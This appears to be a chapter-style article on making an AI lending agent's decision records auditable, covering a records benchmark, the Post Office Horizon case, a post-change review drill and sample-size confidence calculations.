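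None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Two AI models reached this finding by reading the source code. People checked a sample of the models' other judgements, but not this one. A lender will probably have to add the second writer itself.

### Checking that records exist

An auditor short of time may only check that the expected kinds of record are present. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) measures how badly this check can fail, using 64 invented cases. The cases cover eight kinds of record, such as reasoning traces and signed approval chains, each in eight conditions. In one condition the evidence is complete, and in the other seven part of it is missing or the identities conflict. A checker must judge whether the records are enough to answer questions about one decision, including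 who acted, on whose authority and under which policy. Passing a case with insufficient records counts as an *overclaim*.

| Check | Cases passed | Overclaims |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a trace? | 56 | 48 (75%) |
| Does a record fit its schema? | 56 | 48 (75%) |
| Is there a ledger or signed entry? | 40 | 32 (50%) |
| Are four expected kinds of document all present? | 8 | 0 |
| Does the record pass the specific rules for its type? | 8 | 0 |

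The three simplest checks passed every case in which the policy evidence was missing. The lender's original line would also have passed them, because it was a well-formed entry, even though it named a policy without its version. When the model, prompt and tool versions were missing, the first two checks again passed all eight cases, but the check for a ledger passed none.

These percentages depend on the mix of cases. Solozobov deliberately made 56 of the 64 insufficient, so a checker that always answered "sufficient" would overclaim on 87.5% of the cases. The figures don't show how often real auditors are misled. The two stricter checks made no mistakes on these cases, so the benchmark doesn't count against checklists in general. But they answer only yes or no, and the lender also needs to know what is missing. Solozobov's own scoring program, which does try to identify the gaps, also avoided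 overclaims but got only 56% of its judgements about individual properties right. The companion paper, *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026), acknowledges that its overclaim figures depend on software built around the theory they are meant to support.

Brown later ran the benchmark on records exported from his Quipu database. A program that read the records' content answered all 512 questions about individual properties correctly, while checks for presence overclaimed on up to 87.5% of cases, no better than always answering "sufficient". Brown was testing his own system, so the perfect score is weak evidence about other systems. But the test also exposed a gap in what Quipu's record of a refusal could prove, which he then closed.

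### The Post Office's reading of its own data

An organisation can hold a good record and still decide against someone using a worse one. This happened at the UK's Post Office, whose branches used an accounting system called Horizon from 2000. Subpostmasters, who ran most of the branches under contract, had to cover the shortfalls that Horizon reported. About 580 of them joined a group lawsuit, *Bates v Post Office*. Fraser (2019), *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, contains the High Court judge's findings on the system.

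In October 2012, a customer at the Lepton branch paid a telephone bill of £76.09. The Post Office's investigators used a reporting system called Credence, which showed that the subpostmaster had reversed the payment. The Post Office charged the branch that amount. The subpostmaster paid but denied making the reversal, and he hired a forensic accountant because he feared for his reputation.

Fujitsu, which ran Horizon, then looked in the system's *audit data*, a fuller record that included every keystroke made in the branch. Horizon itself had generated the reversal while automatically recovering from a failed transaction. The reversal in Credence was real, but no separate code identified reversals made by the system, so anyone reading the entry would attribute it to the subpostmaster. Helen Rose, who investigated for the Post Office, wrote that "we cannot clearly see what has happened on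 the data available to us". She warned that people could misinterpret the same data in prosecutions and recommended labelling the system's reversals. A Post Office director told the court that she didn't believe anyone had acted on the recommendation.

The missing label would have fitted in one extra column. The equivalent gap in the loan record would be an entry such as "application withdrawn" that doesn't show whether the applicant, an employee or the agent withdrew it.

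Fraser describes a similar problem with transactions that Fujitsu inserted remotely. In the older version of Horizon, Fujitsu staff could insert a transaction under a counter number the branch was using, and it would then look to the subpostmaster like the branch's own. Fujitsu's chief architect for Horizon learned this only in 2019, shortly before he gave evidence.

Careful handling of the data did not solve these problems. The Fujitsu employee who gave evidence about extracting audit data described a process for passing it securely to the Post Office, but added, "It's not our concern of what's in the data." The Post Office didn't consult the full audit data before deciding how to handle discrepancies. Fujitsu charged for requests above a certain number, and some Post Office documents suggest the charge discouraged staff from making them. Fraser accepted that the Post Office didn't need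 to consult the audit data for every routine correction, but found that it should have done so whenever it was in dispute with a subpostmaster.

The consequences went far beyond £76.09. In *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 subpostmaster convictions that had depended on Horizon's reliability.

Missing context explains only part of this. Fraser found numerous bugs in Horizon, and a correctly labelled record of a wrong balance would still have been wrong. Horizon was also conventional software, with no AI agent making decisions. But the Lepton case shows how someone can draw a false conclusion about a person from a genuine entry when the correcting evidence is in another system. The lender's core record, which most reviewers will use, carries the same risk. The lender's complaints procedure should require staff to open the full context whenever an applicant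 disputes what happened.

### A drill after every change

The lender can test its records by giving old ones to someone who didn't help build the system. It should do this after each policy or model change, while staff still remember how things worked before.

1. **List the decisions from an independent source**, such as the letter service or the bank. A sample drawn from the decision records can't include a decision that has no record.
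2. **Draw a random sample from before the change.** Add a few difficult cases, such as overrides and decisions near the ceiling, but score them separately.
3. **Write the correct answers first.** Someone who knows the old rules should do this, using the income service's log and the credit committee's minutes where possible.
4. **Hand over only the records and the items they point to.** The reader may not use live systems or ask the credit team for help.
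5. **Collect the answers to the first two questions below before handing over the current policy and configuration manifest.** Otherwise the reader may apply today's ceiling to an old case, as the reviewer did in December 2026.
6. **Count the records by machine.** Compare them with the independent list in both directions, since readers are bad at noticing omissions.

The scores should cover the three questions that a complaint can raise. For D-0417, the answers would be:

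| Question | Correct answer | A likely wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The agent declined at 42%, based on debts of 1,260 and after-tax income of 3,000, and nobody reviewed it | "A person probably checked it" |
| Was it right under the rules of the day? | Yes, version 3 of C-12 required a decline above 40% | "No, the ceiling is 45%" |
| Would it be decided the same way now? | The current ceiling doesn't require a decline, but only a rerun can show what the agent would do | "It would be approved, so the decline was a mistake" |

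Each answer can be right, wrong or "undecidable", and an undecidable answer should name the missing item. The lender should count wrong answers separately from undecidable ones. A reader of the original one-line record who answers "I need the version of C-12" has found a gap that the lender can fix, while one who answers "breach" has shown that the record misleads people. Running this drill in June 2025 would have revealed the missing version and the missing income figure 18 months before the complaint.

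The lender could also mix in some records with known faults. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from complete records, deleting fields or whole entries, and re-signing the shortened log. The score would include how often readers correctly answer "undecidable" and how often they wrongly report a violation.

### What sixty successes prove

Suppose the reader answers all three questions correctly for each of 60 randomly chosen decisions. The failure rate among all the lender's records could still be well above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of drawing 60 usable records in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 60 times. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

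```
(1 − p)^60 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.0487, or about 4.9%
```

At 5,000 decisions a week, a failure rate of 4.9% would mean about 245 unusable records every week. Larger samples lower the limit slowly:

| Successes without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

One failure among the 60 cases raises the limit to about 7.7%. At up to an hour per case, the reader could need 60 hours to finish. The lender might reserve the 60-case test for a new policy version or model and use ten cases for smaller changes, as long as it doesn't present ten successes as proof that its records work.

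The calculation applies only to the group of decisions the lender sampled from. The lender can infer little about configuration 32 from sixty good records made under configuration 31, because somebody may have forgotten to save the new income schema. That mistake would affect every decision under configuration 32, so even a small sample of those decisions would probably reveal it. A sample of 60 would miss a fault that affects one case in 200, such as a dropped reply, about three times in four. The lender is more likely to find that kind of fault by comparing every record with the independent log.

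When a reader fails, the lender should first check whether many decisions share the missing item. Someone may still have a copy a week after the change. The lender should recover it, add it as a dated entry without altering the old records, and give the same cases to a new reader.
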